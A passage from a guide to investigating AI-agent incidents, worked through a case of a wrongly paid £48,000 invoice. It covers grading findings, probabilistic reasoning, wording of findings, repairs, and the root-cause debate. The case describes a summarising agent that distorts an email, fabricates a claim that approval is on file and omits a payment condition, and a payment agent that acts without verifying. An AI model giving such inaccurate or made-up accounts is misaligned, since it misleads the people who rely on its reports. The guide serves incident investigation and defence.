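If the company didn't keep the system prompt, the investigator can't rule out that it contained a line about approval. The sentence about the new account still conflicts with the email, but the prompt may have contained newer information about the account. The phone condition is still missing from the summary, possibly because the prompt included an instruction to leave out conditions.

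If the email was forged, the text findings still hold, because they don't depend on whether the email was true. But the response now involves the bank's fraud team and probably the police. The company should also confirm a new account by calling a number it had before the email arrived, because a forger might include "confirm by phone" to seem careful and give a number that he answers himself.

### Grading the findings

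Transport investigators have long had to report conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully settle. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* sets two tests for a contributing factor: whether it existed, and whether it had an influence. A factor passes the second test only if it is probable (at least 66% likely) that without it the accident, its full consequences or another contributing factor would not have happened.

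The two tests are useful for agents because their results often differ in strength. Anyone can see the distortion by comparing the email with the summary, but its influence on the payment is only probable, because the payment happened once and a replay shows only what the agent tends to do.

Three grades cover most findings:

- A finding is established if another person could check it from the records, and the records leave no reasonable alternative.
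- It is probable if the investigator judges it at least 66% likely and can list the evidence for and against it.
- It is unresolved if the available evidence can't settle it.

The ATSB reports some unresolved factors as "other factors that increased risk", and warns that this label doesn't mean they had no part in the accident. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) also states how probable its findings are. According to TAIC's *evidence analysis*, staff who haven't worked on the case help test the analysis, a practice that a company could easily copy.

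#### How far back a cause can lie

The sentence limit is two steps away from the payment. If the replay rates were exact, at least 75% of the omissions under the limit wouldn't have happened without it (12 of 16). In the same way, at least 80% of the payments after the original summary wouldn't have happened if the condition had been there (16 of 20). Treating both shares as probabilities, and the two steps as independent, the chance that the limit led to the payment through this omission is

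$$0.75 \times 0.80 = 0.60$$

Each link passes the 66% test, but the whole chain doesn't. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, a 2008 report by Michael Walker and Kym Bills, explains that the bureau judges each link separately because this finds more of the remote problems that an organisation can fix. Investigations meant to determine responsibility generally relate each factor directly to the accident. This evidence gives the company good reason to remove the limit. If it wanted to recover the £48,000 from whoever supplied the prompt, it would have to rely on the 60% figure for the whole chain, which is only slightly above the 50% that civil courts in Australia require.

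#### Evidence for a cause and the probability of the cause

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) sets out how experts should report their conclusions in criminal cases in England and Wales. It doesn't bind a company's investigator, but it warns against the prosecutor's fallacy, a mistake that is easy to make with replay results.

Suppose the system prompt is missing, and staff sometimes add notes about approvals to it. The investigator rebuilds the prompt from a template and runs the summarising step 50 times with such a note and 50 times without. "Approval is on file" appears in 44 runs with the note and 2 runs without it. The sentence is therefore 22 times as probable if the note was there:

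$$\frac{44/50}{2/50} = 22$$

Whether the note was probably there also depends on how often staff add such notes, just as the probability behind a detector's alarm depends on the starting rate. The probability is about 18% if staff add such a note to one prompt in a hundred, and about 96% if they add it to half. The regulator wants experts to report how strongly their observations favour one explanation over another, and to state clearly that this isn't the probability that the explanation is true. A company's investigator usually has to estimate that probability too, so the report should include the assumed starting rate, here 1% or 50%.

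### Wording the findings

The regulator distinguishes the fact "I found none of the material" from the claim "None of the material was present", which may be false. An investigator who found no approval in the finance system should likewise describe the search, since an approval might exist on paper. The regulator also advises against the phrase "consistent with" when an expert has only one side's account, because the findings may fit other explanations equally well. "The payment is consistent with a hallucination" has this problem. The blogger at tianpan.co calls "the model hallucinated" a description of a symptom, which is fair, since the phrase doesn't identify what to repair.

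An established finding:

The supplier wrote on 14 May that it might change accounts next quarter. The summarising agent had the full email when it wrote on 20 May that the supplier had moved to a new account. This evidence establishes that the summary distorted the email.

A probable one:

> The missing phone condition probably contributed to the payment. In replays with the same model version and settings, the payment agent used the new account in 20 of 20 runs with the original summary and in 4 of 20 when we added the condition. We cannot show directly what the agent would have done on 20 May.

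And an unresolved one, for the version of the case without the system prompt:

> We searched the finance system and the surviving records of the run and found no approval for this invoice. The company did not keep the system prompt, which could have contained a statement that approval was on file, so we don't know whether the model invented the claim. A copy of the prompt as it stood on 20 May would settle this.

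The regulator also treats criminal liability as a question for the court, separate from where material came from and what someone did. In the forged-email version, the investigator can report that the message didn't come from the supplier's mail server, but others must decide whether a particular person committed fraud.

### Choosing the repairs

| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| Wrong number in the supplier's email | Confirm new accounts by calling a number already on file |
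| Distortion of "may change" | Give the payment agent the original sentence along with the summary |
| Fabricated approval | Require an approval reference in the summary, and allow "none found" |
| Suppressed phone condition | Drop the three-sentence limit and add a field for conditions on payment |
| Permission to pay without a check | Have the payment tool verify the approval and the account itself |
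| Email cut before delivery | Change how the program trims documents |
| False memory note | Correct the note and review the runs that read it |
| Missing system prompt | Log the complete request |
| Forged email | Strengthen the checks on incoming email |

The Coalition for Secure AI groups repairs by level: data, model, deployment and output. Correcting a memory note repairs the data, and changing the prompt repairs the deployment. Nothing in this case requires retraining the model.

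Adding "Check approvals carefully" to the prompt is easy but may not prevent a recurrence. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital that relied on similar measures after a patient received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. The review found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility, training, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later another patient there received the wrong lens, this time picked by the surgeon.

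Peerally and colleagues found few studies of how well such measures work, but the evidence they cite suggests that health care investigators tend to settle for weak ones. Health care organisations also implement only some of the recommended actions, with estimates ranging from 45% to 70%.

The company should therefore check that someone made each repair, and then test it. To do this, the company can run the contract and the email through the repaired system many times, along with other documents that contain conditions. The blogger at tianpan.co also recommends monitoring the system for a period afterwards.

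### The argument over root causes

Many organisations would expect the investigation to end with a root cause. A common way to find one is the "five whys", which means asking why repeatedly until the answer seems fundamental. Here the answers might be:

1. The agent paid the wrong account because the summary gave the move as a fact.
2. The summary did so because it lost the word "may".
3. It lost the word because the summary had to be short.
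4. It had to be short because of the three-sentence limit.
5. The limit existed because managers had complained about long summaries.

Most of these answers are plausible, though the replay of the limit tested only the missing condition, not the lost "may". But the list leaves out the invented approval and the payment agent's permissions, because each question follows up only one answer. Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, notes that bodies such as the World Health Organization promote the technique in health care, but argues that its popularity isn't based on evidence that it works.

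The physician Richard Cook objects to the idea of a root cause. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, he argues that complex systems have many layers of defence, so a disaster needs several faults at once, and none of them is enough alone. A post from software operations, *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), applies his view to computer systems. The replay results fit this view well, because the payment depended on the distortion, the fabrication and the suppression together, and on a tool that didn't check.

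Defenders of root cause analysis reply that it gives bad results when people do it badly. Vincent Theobald-Vega, a health and safety expert, made this argument to a software blogger and recommended a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The blogger read the guide but still concluded, in *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025), that the method rests on a wrong model of how complex systems fail. Peerally and colleagues call the method promising but regard its name as a key problem, because it implies a single, linear cause.

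The disagreement matters less if "root causes" is plural, as in the NIST guidance. An investigator can follow several chains of causes and still miss how they combine, but changing parts of the context one at a time and then together can reveal some of those combinations. A company that accepts Cook's position that everything contributed still has to decide what to fix first. In this case the payment tool is the best place to start, because a check there also stops payments that result from errors nobody has seen yet.

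Cook argues that remedies after an accident usually make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail. For example, if the approval system goes offline on the day an urgent invoice is due, someone may switch the check off and forget to switch it back on. The company should decide in advance who can override the check, and log every override.

Some incident forms have only one box for the root cause. The investigator could enter "The payment tool accepted an unverified approval" and attach the full list of causes with their grades. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* urges insurers to ask for reports that cover all three of Ezell and colleagues' groups, so a company with insurance for its AI agents may need the full list anyway.
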